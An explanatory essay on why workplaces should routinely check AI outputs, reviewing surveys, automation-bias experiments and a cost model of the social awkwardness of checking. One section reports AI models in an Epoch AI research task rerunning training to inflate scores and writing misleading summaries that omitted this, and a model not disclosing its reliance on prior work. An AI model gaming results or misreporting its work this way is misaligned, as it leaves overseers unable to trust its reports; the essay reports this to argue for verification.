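# Making the checking of AI outputs a normal part of work in organisations

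## What it means to check an AI output, and why few people do it

Office workers now use AI systems to draft reports, analyse data, summarise documents and write software. These systems make mistakes, so many employers expect staff to check the output before anyone acts on it. Staff often skip the check because it takes time and can look like distrust of the colleague who prepared the work or the manager who approved it. One remedy is to check everyone's work routinely, so that nobody has to explain why they checked a particular person's work.

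Suppose an analyst at a retail company reads in an AI-drafted quarterly report that customer returns fell 12%. The analyst remembers a bad few weeks in the warehouse and doubts the number. Checking it against the source spreadsheet on the shared drive would take ten minutes. But the head of department has already forwarded the report to the whole team with a note praising it. If the figure is right, the analyst will have lost ten minutes. If it is wrong, somebody will have to tell the head of department. If the analyst does nothing, probably nothing bad will happen, because most figures in these reports are right.

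### What counts as checking

Verification, or checking, means comparing an AI output with evidence that does not come from that output, before acting on it. For the analyst, that evidence is the spreadsheet. Rereading the report does not count, however carefully it is done, because every sentence in the report comes from the same system. A wrong figure will often fit the paragraph around it, since the system wrote the paragraph to go with the figure. Asking the system whether it is sure does not count either, because its answer is just more output.

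An output seems plausible when it agrees with what one already believes. Judging plausibility catches absurd errors, and it is how the analyst came to doubt the returns figure. But an output still needs to be checked, whether or not it seems plausible.

The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) illustrates the difference with a fictional financial analyst called Michael. Late on a Friday, Michael uploads last quarter's numbers to an AI assistant, skims the summary and sends it to the chief financial officer. At Monday's review, three figures do not match the source spreadsheet, which Michael had all along but never opened.

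People can check an AI output without redoing the work. In a survey of US engineers reported by Allwork.Space (2026), 52% said they run quick manual calculations to check AI outputs, and 29% said they cross-reference textbooks or industry manuals. A rough calculation will miss small errors, but it compares the output with something independent of it.

### Four situations at work

Checking the work against the spreadsheet involves the same task whoever does it, but the consequences for that person depend on whose work it is and who has already approved it.

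Checking the output of one's own AI tool is the easiest case, because nobody else needs to know and it mostly just takes time. A knowledgeable colleague is often the quickest source of outside evidence, but that help may be getting harder to get. In a survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey (2026), 23% of workers who use AI said they had told a colleague to ask an AI system first, before offering their own help.

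Someone checking a colleague's work may not know that AI helped produce it. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a survey covering 47 countries, found that 57% of employees admitted to using AI without disclosing it, for example by presenting AI-generated content as their own. A question about a strange number may therefore sound like doubt about the colleague's competence, even when the number came from AI.

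The analyst's case is harder still, because the analyst has to question an AI recommendation that a superior endorses. Superiors may also be more inclined than their staff to trust AI. In an August 2026 survey of 5,002 US office workers who use AI, conducted by the workplace research company Charter, 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers said they trust AI more than their own judgment, compared with 16.3% of staff without managerial duties (Peck, 2026, *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves*). Peck pointed out that Charter measured what executives say about their trust, not whether they follow AI advice in important decisions.

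Another position is having one's own work checked. Whoever prepared the quarterly report will at some point get it back with a question from the analyst, and their reaction will affect whether the analyst asks again. Most people who work with AI will be in several of these positions in the same week, so few will support a checking rule that suits reviewers but humiliates authors.

### Terms from research on automation

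Much of the vocabulary for discussing how people check AI outputs comes from psychologists and engineers who were studying how people rely on machines in cockpits and control rooms long before chatbots existed.

Automation bias is following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. An analyst who repeats an AI report's false returns figure to a client makes the first mistake. The second is easier to overlook, because a report that leaves out a failing supplier gives nobody a reason to ask about suppliers.

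Automation complacency is monitoring a machine less closely because it has usually been right. It is a matter of attention, so someone who stops opening the spreadsheet after twenty accurate reports is complacent even if the twenty-first is accurate too. This is understandable, because watching a reliable machine closely is dull and seldom catches an error. But the good record that makes people relax also leaves them unprepared for the rare failure. Researchers try to measure the size of this effect in experiments on deference to AI.

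A person who doubts an AI output can challenge it, override it, or both. To challenge is to tell the person responsible that a recommendation or action may be wrong. To override is to decide to act against an AI recommendation. The analyst who writes to the head of department is challenging the figure, and the head who then replaces it is overriding it. Junior staff often lack the authority to override anything, but they can still challenge. People also override without challenging, when they correct the number and tell no one. The report is then right, but the rest of the team keeps trusting the tool as before.

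Researchers call an organisation high-reliability if it runs complex, dangerous operations over long periods with far fewer serious accidents than the danger would suggest. The standard examples are aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power plants. People in these organisations treat small anomalies as early warnings and expect even the most junior person present to speak up. Offices can borrow some of these habits, but they get much less feedback on which checks they need. A mistake on a flight deck is usually obvious within seconds, whereas a wrong figure in a quarterly report may surface months later or never.

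### How often people check

The broadest figures come from Gillespie and colleagues, who surveyed 48,340 people, at least 1,000 in each country. The workplace findings cover only the employees among them, who numbered more than 32,000 according to the University of Melbourne's *Media and Events* page.

The survey asked these employees how often, at work, they had "relied on AI output without evaluating the information". The widely quoted 66% who had done so combines 24% who answered "rarely" and 42% who answered "sometimes" or more often. The other 34% said never. Similarly, the 56% who said they had made mistakes in their work due to AI combines 25% who answered "rarely" and 31% who answered "sometimes" or more often.

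Asked in the same survey how often they verify the accuracy of AI output before using it, 56% of employees said most of the time or always, 40% said rarely or sometimes, and 4% said never. These answers are compatible with the 66% figure, because that figure counts anyone who has ever used an output without checking it, while these answers describe what people usually do. Somebody who checks nine reports out of ten would be counted in both the 66% and the 56%.

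Both numbers are self-reported. Gillespie and colleagues warned that employees may under-report careless use even in an anonymous survey. Some respondents probably also count an attentive reread as verifying, which would push the 56% up. Gillespie and colleagues carried out the fieldwork between November 2024 and mid-January 2025, with part of the funding from the consultancy KPMG. The data are now nearly two years old, and the tools have changed a great deal since.

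A survey by Resume Now, a company that sells résumé-building tools, similarly found that 40% of workers review AI output every time and 25% most of the time. The other 35% either usually trust the output as it stands (18%) or review it only when something seems off (17%). Trade and Industry Development's *More Than a Third of Workers Say They Rarely Check AI Output* reports that 52% of workers in the same survey said AI plays some role in their typical workweek. The survey asked about "reviewing", a looser word than verifying, so the shares who review output regularly are best read as upper limits on how many verify it.

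*One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) has the best sample of the surveys, but its questions did not cover checking. The research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos questioned 1,106 employed US adults in July 2026, from a panel that Ipsos recruits by sampling home addresses. Across the tasks where these workers used AI, they kept 66% of outputs unchanged or with only minor edits. The match with the 66% in the Melbourne survey is a coincidence. Light editing is weak evidence of careless use, because a worker who compares every figure with its source and finds them all correct will also change nothing.

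In a survey by CNBC and SurveyMonkey, 58% of AI users said they try to figure a task out before turning to AI, and only 6% said they go to AI first. CNBC and SurveyMonkey saw "no signs of overreliance" in these results, but the results show when people turn to AI, not what they do with its answer. People can think hard about a problem and still accept a chatbot's answer without testing it.

A little over half of workers say they usually check AI outputs, and a minority say they always do. That is considerably more than the "barely any workers" who verify what AI tells them according to the headline of Cawley (2026), *This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem*. These figures are still a poor basis for relying on any particular report, because its reader cannot tell whether the author checked it.

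### Why people skip it

Part of the reason few people check AI outputs is the nature of the task. Wilkins (2026), in *AI Is Still So Riddled With Errors*, quotes Karen Feigh, a professor of cognitive engineering at the Georgia Institute of Technology, on the difference between making something and verifying it. People generally know when something they are making is finished, but a person checking an AI draft has to decide what to check and how, without knowing whether it contains an error or what the error would look like. Checking therefore has no natural end point, which makes it easy to cut short under a deadline.

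Gillespie and colleagues modelled what predicts critical engagement with AI at work and found that employees who trusted AI more scrutinised it less (coefficient −0.24). Knowledge of AI was the strongest positive predictor (0.41). Employees under more strain at work also reported more complacent use. These are correlations from a single survey, so they cannot establish that trust makes employees check less, though that is the natural reading.

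Training may not be enough to solve the problem. In the same data, employees with AI training were more likely to engage critically most of the time (53%, against 40% of those without), but they were also more likely to report inappropriate or complacent use (63% against 46%). The second difference held after the researchers allowed for how often people used AI. Training may teach people how to check AI outputs without making clear when they must do so.

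In a CNBC and SurveyMonkey survey, 55% of workers said their employer had no official AI policy. Without a rule, workers decide for themselves whether to check an output, and those who check a colleague's work may be asked why. This awkwardness discourages checking, as does the time it takes.

### Why capable models still need checking

A test by Epoch AI shows why people still need to check the reports of even the strongest AI systems against something else. In 2026 these systems prove major theorems and finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

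*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked two models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a new way to improve a language model after its initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Epoch AI compared their techniques with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% once Epoch AI allowed for how much it slowed training.

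The write-ups made the work look better than it was. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely, and the transcripts of their work show that both had recognised this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also described the models' mechanisms in detail without making clear that the mechanisms did little or came from existing work.

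Owen and Bye judged that the claims of novelty "weren't directly untrue". The write-ups were misleading because of what they omitted, and rereading them would not reveal the omissions. The researchers had to check the transcripts and compare scores at matched running times, which is verification in the strict sense. They concluded that a person would need to check all of the models' research carefully. A newer model, GPT-6 Astra, scored higher in a later run, but it did not mention that it had built its method on the published human one, which had probably been in its training data.

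This was a single, unusually hard task, and a model writing a quarterly report would have less occasion to make a failure look like a success. But models have fallen short on ordinary work too. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own office, and none met the standard the organisation sets for its employees. Better models will presumably make fewer errors that a reader can spot on the page, so a larger share of the remaining errors will be the kind Epoch AI found in the transcripts. Someone who reviews AI output only when something seems off, as 17% of Resume Now's respondents do, would probably have accepted both write-ups.

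## Finding out how far staff defer to AI

An employer can use a survey to learn how often staff say they check AI output, but not how often they would accept a wrong answer. To measure that second rate, researchers give people advice that is wrong in places and compare their accuracy with that of people who got correct advice or none. In an experiment on the analyst's quarterly report, the researchers would insert the false 12% themselves and see who passed it on.

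A full comparison measures how often people are right when they work alone, with correct AI advice, and with wrong AI advice. Suppose staff get 80% of decisions right alone, 90% with correct advice and 60% with wrong advice. Correct advice then raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 20, so the AI helps overall as long as it is wrong less than a third of the time. Many experiments measure only two of the three rates, so their results are harder to interpret than they look.

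### Physicians with a chatbot

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases in 75 minutes. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that each case came with a recommendation from ChatGPT-4o, which the physicians could consult or ignore. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations, while the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, the researchers meant the errors to be subtle but detectable by a trained doctor.

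Three other physicians, who did not know who had received which advice, scored the answers on the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases in the group with unaltered advice and 76.1% in the group with flawed advice.

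The 73.3% is an average over all six cases, and the advice was sound in three of them. If the physicians did as well as the other group on those three, they must have scored about 23 points lower than that group on the three with errors. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

This trial was small and used fictitious cases, so a careless answer could not harm a patient. It also had no group working without AI, so some of the gap may come from physicians who recognised the bad advice but lacked the good advice the other group received. Because all the physicians had the 20 hours of training, the trial shows that the training did not prevent the problem, but it cannot show whether the training helped.

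### Comparisons with working alone

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an older experiment that did include people working without a machine's help. In a simple flight simulator, 80 students watched gauges and a map and pressed a button whenever something needed a response. Half of them had an automated aid that announced these events, but it failed to announce 6 of the 100. Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of those six events, while students with it missed 2.44. Across all 100 events, however, the students with the aid did better, responding correctly to about 89, compared with 84 for those without it.

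The aid also gave six false instructions. The students knew that the aid sometimes erred and that the gauges and map never did, but they followed 3.92 of the six on average. They could have avoided this by looking at another part of the screen, without any expertise or extra information.

Consultants have made similar mistakes in office work. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) studied how AI affects knowledge workers' productivity and the quality of their work. For one task, the Boston Consulting Group combined a tricky statistical issue with misleading data so that the AI would get it wrong. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, reports that consultants solved it 84% of the time without AI and 60 to 70% of the time with it. These figures show what can happen when the AI fails, but they don't measure how often it fails, because the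 firm chose the task to defeat it.

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images, first without AI and then, two weeks later, with the predictions of a real AI system. The system was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest. The AI helped on average. Without time pressure, the experts' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points.

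One common genetic test, though, depends on whether tumour cells make up at least 25% of the sample. In 38 of the 560 assessments (7%), an expert who had correctly judged whether the sample met that threshold switched to the wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI prediction. In 29, an expert switched from the wrong answer to the right one after seeing a correct prediction. No group repeated the task without the AI, so some of these switches may be ordinary inconsistency between two sittings.

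A ten-second countdown on half the images made experts' wrong switches worse but no more common. When experts switched wrongly, they missed the true value by 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. Each condition had only 19 wrong switches, so the comparison is rough.

Rosbach and colleagues also measured how far the experts moved towards the AI. The usual measure is called the weight of advice:

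weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the analyst guesses that returns fell 8%, reads 12% in the AI report and settles on 9%, the weight is 0.25. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice and 1 means adopting it. The pathology experts averaged 0.51 on a variant of this measure. Earlier research cited by Rosbach and colleagues found that people usually move only about 30% of the way towards advice, although moving halfway is reasonable when the advice is well meant and independent of one's own estimate. The experts' average therefore doesn't prove bias. Worryingly, though, they also moved towards wrong predictions, if less strongly.

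### How much experience helps

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for breast images. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but twelve of the other forty were wrong.

When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 19.8% among the inexperienced, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced.

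This experiment used no actual AI system, so *Augmentation or erosion?*, a later review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against generalising the experiment's figures directly to practice. The experiment is best read as evidence that experts can defer heavily, not as an estimate of how heavily radiologists defer today. Its figures are also not comparable with the 7% from pathology, because Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases where the suggestion was wrong, while Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including the many where the AI was right.

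Experience sometimes protects people from following AI errors. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025), nine readers examined brain scans with and without AI. On scans where the AI had flagged an aneurysm that was not there, inexperienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable without its help and only 23.3% with it. Very experienced readers judged 63.3% unremarkable either way. Each figure is based on just 30 readings, but the pathology experts with longer experience also tended to rely less on the AI.

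People may also take more care over work that matters to them. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) sorted earlier experiments by who took part. Five of the nine that found automation bias had used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake. Where experts did a task resembling their real job, the evidence for the bias was much weaker or absent. But the physicians in Pakistan were also experts, and the planted errors still made their work considerably worse, so an employer should not assume that professional staff are safe from the bias. Results from other people's staff are a poor guide to an employer's own, because they may overstate or understate the bias.

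### When checking takes effort

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when objecting to an AI's answer creates more work. The researchers paid 2,784 people online to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The participants believed an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each person saw ten figures, and the researchers scored the last seven, of which four were wrong.

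Half the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they marked a figure as wrong. They marked fewer figures as wrong than the other half did and missed more errors, but they also raised fewer false alarms, so their accuracy was no worse (68% against 66%). The effect was small, but it matters to an employer who worries mainly about missed errors. A reviewer who has to correct every figure they flag has a reason to flag fewer. It would be better to let reviewers report a suspect figure and leave the correction to whoever produced it.

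A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants made no difference, though at £0.75 it may have been too small to have an effect. Attitudes to AI mattered more. Among participants who had answered an earlier survey, those sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures.

Motivation could have helped only so much, because some errors were hard to spot without knowing the subject. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of figures that broke the reporting rules, even though every screen showed those rules. An office reviewer may likewise confirm that a figure matches the spreadsheet without realising it is the wrong figure to use.

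The quality of the AI can also affect how hard people try. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, explains this with a simple model of a recruiter. The AI gives each applicant a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the number *a* measures how precise the AI is. If half of all applicants are good, the chance that an applicant with score *s* is good is:

P = sᵃ⁻¹ ÷ (sᵃ⁻¹ + (1 − s)ᵃ⁻¹)

The recruiter can go along with the AI, or spend effort worth *C* studying the application and be sure of the right decision. Studying it is worthwhile only when the AI leaves enough doubt, with *P* between *C* and 1 − *C*. For example, when *C* is 0.1 and the score is 0.7, an applicant scored by a weak AI (*a* = 2) has a 70% chance of being good, so the recruiter studies the application. With a stronger AI (*a* = 5), the chance is 97%, so the recruiter accepts the AI's verdict and is wrong about 3% of the time.

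In the model, recruiters make mistakes only when the AI is neither useless nor perfect. They are always right with a useless AI because they read everything, and with a perfect one because the AI is always right. Dell'Acqua acknowledges that it is unrealistic to assume effort guarantees a right answer, but the main point does not depend on that assumption. It can be sensible for a worker to stop checking a good tool, even if the employer would have preferred the check.

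Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a job that needed mathematics. Dell'Acqua based the right answers on the applicants' scores in an international skills test. Some recruiters had no AI. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, the others had an AI that was right about 99%, 85% or 75% of the time, and they knew how accurate theirs was. Recruiters with the 75% version spent more time on each application and followed the AI less automatically than those with the 85% version. Dell'Acqua also found that they judged the applicants more accurately.

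That last result is weaker than it sounds. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, calculated from Dell'Acqua's tables that recruiters made the right decision 72.3% of the time with no AI, 75.4% with the worse version and 74.4% with the better one. The difference between the two versions was statistically significant only on a measure that took the recruiters' confidence into account, and only barely. Dell'Acqua had also described the better AI to recruiters more warmly, so they may have been responding to the description as well as to the AI's accuracy. Collins is more confident in the results on time and effort. It seems fair to conclude that people try less hard with a better tool, but not that they make worse decisions.

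### Rejecting good advice

Collins also pointed out that the better AI in the same figures was right 85% of the time, so recruiters who had always followed it would have beaten those who used their own judgment by more than ten points. These recruiters lost more accuracy by overruling good advice than by accepting bad advice.

Physicians have made the same mistake. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared physicians who had access to a language model with physicians who had only their usual resources. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the physicians with the usual resources, yet access to it did not significantly improve physicians' diagnoses. The pathology experts also resisted, rarely accepting a prediction that put a sample on the other side of the 25% line from their own estimate, whether or not the prediction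 was right.

This makes general warnings against AI a poor remedy. Staff who come to distrust a tool will catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers, as the sceptics did in the experiment by Beck and colleagues. AI systems have become much better since Goh's trial, so staff now lose more by ignoring them. Checking involves little or none of this trade-off, because a person who opens the source spreadsheet can accept a right figure as well as reject a wrong one.

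Checking takes time, so how much staff check should match the risk, which depends on how likely an output is to be wrong and how much harm an error would do. An employer might want every figure in a loan application checked but hardly any in the notes of a routine meeting. The employer should therefore measure both how often staff accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, because a reviewer who rejected everything would get a perfect score on the first measure alone.

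### Attempts to reduce deference

Telling people to check seems to do little. In a second experiment, Skitka gave 144 students a similar flight task, and half of them saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the automated aid. This made no difference, and neither did telling students during training that they must verify every instruction. Students who had the two forms of automation bias explained to them followed fewer false instructions, an average of 2.59 out of six against 3.84 with ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events as the others.

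*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent trial, in which the warning varied from case to case. In the trial, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the recommendations contained planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, together with an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. The researchers derived these ratings from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw the extra cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

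The benefit could therefore be quite small or rather large, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. A traffic light might work where "Verify" failed because a red light on one case in six helps physicians choose which outputs to check, which a warning on every output cannot do. But if the other models share the mistake, the light will be green and the physician will have another reason not to check.

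Making people accountable is a popular suggestion. In RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Accuracy*, an interview about the mammography study, Dratsch said that users who feel accountable for their own decisions may show less automation bias, but the study did not test this. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested the idea in *Automation Bias* by putting pilots through simulated flights and telling some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whatever the researchers had told them. But the researchers found this only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check.

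In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) reported better results for people who saw themselves as accountable, in two groups of participants. In an Arizona State University thesis, Wilkins (not the journalist mentioned earlier) cites a further experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) as evidence that accountability improves performance. Wilkins also notes that there is little research on accountability when people work with machines. On this evidence, employers should not expect much from adding a line to the AI policy saying that staff are responsible for their output, because staff have to feel responsible and the experiments do not establish how to achieve that.

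### What people working alone cannot show

Nearly everyone in these experiments worked alone on cases that a researcher had prepared. No colleague had written the AI output, no manager had praised it, and participants could check it as much as they liked without anyone wondering why. They deferred anyway, so people will let AI errors through even in a workplace where checking is never awkward. Making checking socially easier therefore cannot be the whole solution.

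But these experiments give almost no evidence of how much more people defer to AI when checking is awkward. The physicians in Pakistan saw a chatbot's recommendation, whereas the analyst sees one that the head of department has approved. Accountability differs too, since participants in a laboratory answer to a researcher who wants accuracy and whom they will probably never meet again, while staff answer to a manager who may want speed as well as accuracy.

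Skitka's second experiment did include pairs, and the second student did not reduce errors, but neither student had anything to fear from the other. Another experiment came close to addressing the question by changing the supposed source of the advice. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (Roy, Rashid and Mia, 2026) summarises how Gaube and colleagues gave clinicians wrong advice, which harmed their accuracy equally whether it was attributed to an AI or to a human expert. This suggests that people defer to advice in general and not only to machines, but the clinicians had no reason to worry about offending an unnamed expert on a screen.

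To measure the effect of social pressure, researchers would have to give people the same wrong AI output with and without an endorsement from someone whose opinion matters to them, and compare how many check it. They would also have to follow people for months, because a single session cannot show how habits change.

### A test for one's own staff

An organisation can estimate how far its staff defer to AI by testing a couple of dozen volunteers for an hour. The test needs a decision that staff already make with AI's help and that has a definite answer, such as whether a supplier met the delivery terms in its contract. Someone who knows the work picks twelve past cases and confirms the right answer to each from the records. They then prepare two AI recommendations for each case, one right and one wrong. A competent colleague should be able to identify the mistake in the wrong one within a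 few minutes by checking the records.

Each volunteer decides four cases without a recommendation, four with a right one and four with a wrong one. Three groups take the cases in different combinations, so that a hard case does not count against only one condition:

| | Cases 1–4 | Cases 5–8 | Cases 9–12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | No recommendation | Right | Wrong |
| Group B | Right | Wrong | No recommendation |
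| Group C | Wrong | No recommendation | Right |

Volunteers should see their twelve cases in random order, with the records one click away. They should only have to choose an answer, because Beck and colleagues found that people are less likely to object when they have to supply a correction. The errors should be of different kinds: a wrong digit, a figure from the wrong year, a misapplied contract term, and a recommendation that leaves out a missed delivery.

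The organiser should tell volunteers beforehand that some recommendations will be wrong, and that nobody will see individual results. The warning will make people more careful than usual, so staff probably defer to AI more in everyday work than in the test. The organiser should run the test on copies, so that no planted error reaches a real supplier.

With 24 volunteers there are 96 decisions in each condition. Suppose volunteers decide 80% of cases correctly on their own, 88% with a right recommendation and 62% with a wrong one. They accepted 38% of the wrong recommendations, but they would have got about 20% of those cases wrong anyway, so the AI accounts for roughly 18 of those 38 percentage points. They also rejected 12% of the right recommendations. This sample is large enough to distinguish a serious problem from a minor one, but too small to rank departments or individual staff.

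The test file can also record whether volunteers opened the records before deciding. If they seldom did, they were judging by plausibility, and more training in the subject will probably not help much. If they opened the records and still missed the errors, they may not know what to look for. If they catch most errors in the test but similar ones keep getting through in real reports, they can check but something in their daily work stops them, perhaps lack of time or reluctance to tell the head of department about an error.

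## Finding out what checking costs the person who does it

In daily work, unlike in a test, checking can mean questioning somebody. It then has a social cost as well as taking time. The social cost is the standing, goodwill or ease that a person expects to lose by checking or asking for a check. An employer needs to know how much of the problem is social before deciding whether to give people more time or make the atmosphere friendlier, since extra time won't help someone who is afraid of annoying the boss.

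### Why a request to check can offend

In their book *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson gave the best-known account of why ordinary requests can offend. They start from the idea that everyone has "face", a public image they want others to respect. People want others to think well of them and to let them get on with things without interference. Brown and Levinson call an act face-threatening if it goes against either wish.

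Asking someone "Could you check this figure?" takes up their time and suggests that their work may be wrong. It can also embarrass the person asking, who admits to not knowing whether the figure is right and may then learn that it was.

Brown and Levinson proposed that the seriousness of a threat is the sum of three things:

seriousness = social distance + the hearer's power over the speaker + how much of an imposition the act is in that culture

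Nobody can measure these in common units, so the formula works best as a list of what makes a request riskier. The analyst from the retail company would readily ask a friend at the next desk to recheck a total, but would hesitate to ask a head of department they hardly know. The risk also varies between workplaces. Auditors routinely ask for evidence and few people take it personally, whereas the same question in a sales team can sound like an accusation. Some later linguists, particularly those studying Japanese, objected that the wish to be left alone is less universal than Brown and Levinson thought, so a multinational employer shouldn't assume that a request causes the same offence in every office.

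The greater the threat, the more people soften what they say, until they only hint or say nothing. Hinting is a poor way to get a figure checked. If the analyst doubts a figure and writes "Returns fell more than I expected!", the head of department may well reply that it's great news, without noticing the doubt.

Much of the offence comes from being singled out. If people check only when they have doubts, those whose work is checked can reasonably infer that somebody doubts it. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites focus groups at an Australian children's hospital in which nurses reported double-checking more when they had less confidence in the colleague involved. A rule that covers everyone's work gives less offence because it singles nobody out.

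When a figure comes from AI, questioning it can sound like asking whether the sender did any work. Someone who works out a figure by hand and gets it wrong has made a mistake, but someone who copies a wrong figure from a chatbot has also failed to check it. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) quotes a reader who learned that AI had written 70% of a text and complained that "there's barely any effort to proofread what the AI wrote".

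### Who stands to lose in each situation

People who check the output of their own AI tool take a social risk only when they need help, because asking a colleague means admitting that they can't judge it themselves.

A colleague's work is often just as easy to check in private. If the spreadsheet is on a shared drive, the checker can open it without the author knowing. Checking becomes awkward when it turns up an error or the checker has to ask the author for the source. If the author hasn't mentioned using AI, even a neutral question about where a number came from forces them to admit it or lie. They have good reason to dread this. Martin Reimann of the University of Arizona found that people trust a colleague less after learning that the colleague used AI, and AZPM, a public broadcaster, reports that trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use.

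Questioning an AI recommendation that a superior has endorsed threatens the superior as well as whoever prepared it. The analyst's question implies that the head of department praised a report without checking it, and everyone on the team has seen the praise. The question may also draw attention to the superior's own use of AI. *Using AI to write work emails?* (Carnevali, 2025) reports a study in which people judged bosses who wrote emails with AI's help more harshly than they judged themselves for doing so.

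Authors whose work is checked bear a burden they didn't choose, because they may feel doubted even when the check is routine. Harjinder Gill, a psychologist at the University of Guelph, similarly suggests in Canadian HR Reporter's *AI makes it harder for workers to admit ‘I don’t know’* (2026) that even managers could feel that staff are checking up on them by asking AI. If an author snaps at one question, checking also becomes socially harder for everyone who hears about it, because they will expect the same reaction.

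### When a check is worth it to the person

A person has reason to check an output when

a × p × d × L > c + s

Here *p* is the chance that the output contains a serious error, *d* is the chance that the check catches it, *L* is the loss if the error gets through, and *a* is the share of that loss that the person checking feels. The cost of the time spent checking is *c*, and the social cost is *s*.

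Suppose a figure has a 2% chance of being seriously wrong, a check would catch the error 70% of the time, and a missed error would cost the company $5,000. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.7 × $5,000 = $70 to the company and costs $20 in working time, so the company should want it. But the person deciding whether to check doesn't lose $5,000 if the figure is wrong. If the blame, embarrassment or extra work would be as bad for them as losing $2,500, the check is worth only $35 to them.

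| Share of the loss felt | Social cost | Benefit to the person | Cost to the person | Do they check? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $0 | $35 | $20 | Yes |
| 0.5 | $30 | $35 | $50 | No |
| 0.1 | $0 | $7 | $20 | No |
| 0.1 | $30 | $7 | $50 | No |

Someone who feels half the loss will check if nobody minds, but a social cost above $15 will stop them. If that cost is $30, they skip a check that would have gained the company $70 for $20 of time. The check would be worth doing even if the company counted the awkwardness as a real cost, because the total cost would be $50.

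Someone who feels only a tenth of the loss won't check even if nobody minds them checking, because the check is worth $7 to them and takes $20 of their time. In this example, a person has to feel at least 29% of the loss before they will check without encouragement. An employer could reduce the cost of the time by making checking part of the job and setting aside hours for it. Making people feel more of the loss is riskier, because staff who fear blame for errors may also fear blame for overriding an AI that was right.

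Nobody works this out in dollars, and people can only guess how others will react, but the rule still helps show when the social cost matters. If remembering the bad weeks in the warehouse raises the analyst's estimate of the chance of an error from 2% to 30%, the check is worth $525 to them, which outweighs most awkward moments. The social cost therefore mainly discourages routine checks, which people can't justify by pointing to something odd. Unfortunately, only routine checks will catch errors that look plausible.

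The calculation also changes if people can check in private, because they then face embarrassment only if they find an error and have to report it. In the example this happens 1.4% of the time, so even embarrassment valued at $500 adds only $7 to the expected cost, and someone who feels half the loss should still check. An employer can make private checking possible by keeping source documents where everyone can open them without asking. Some people may still prefer not to look, since anyone who finds an error has to either report it or knowingly let it pass.

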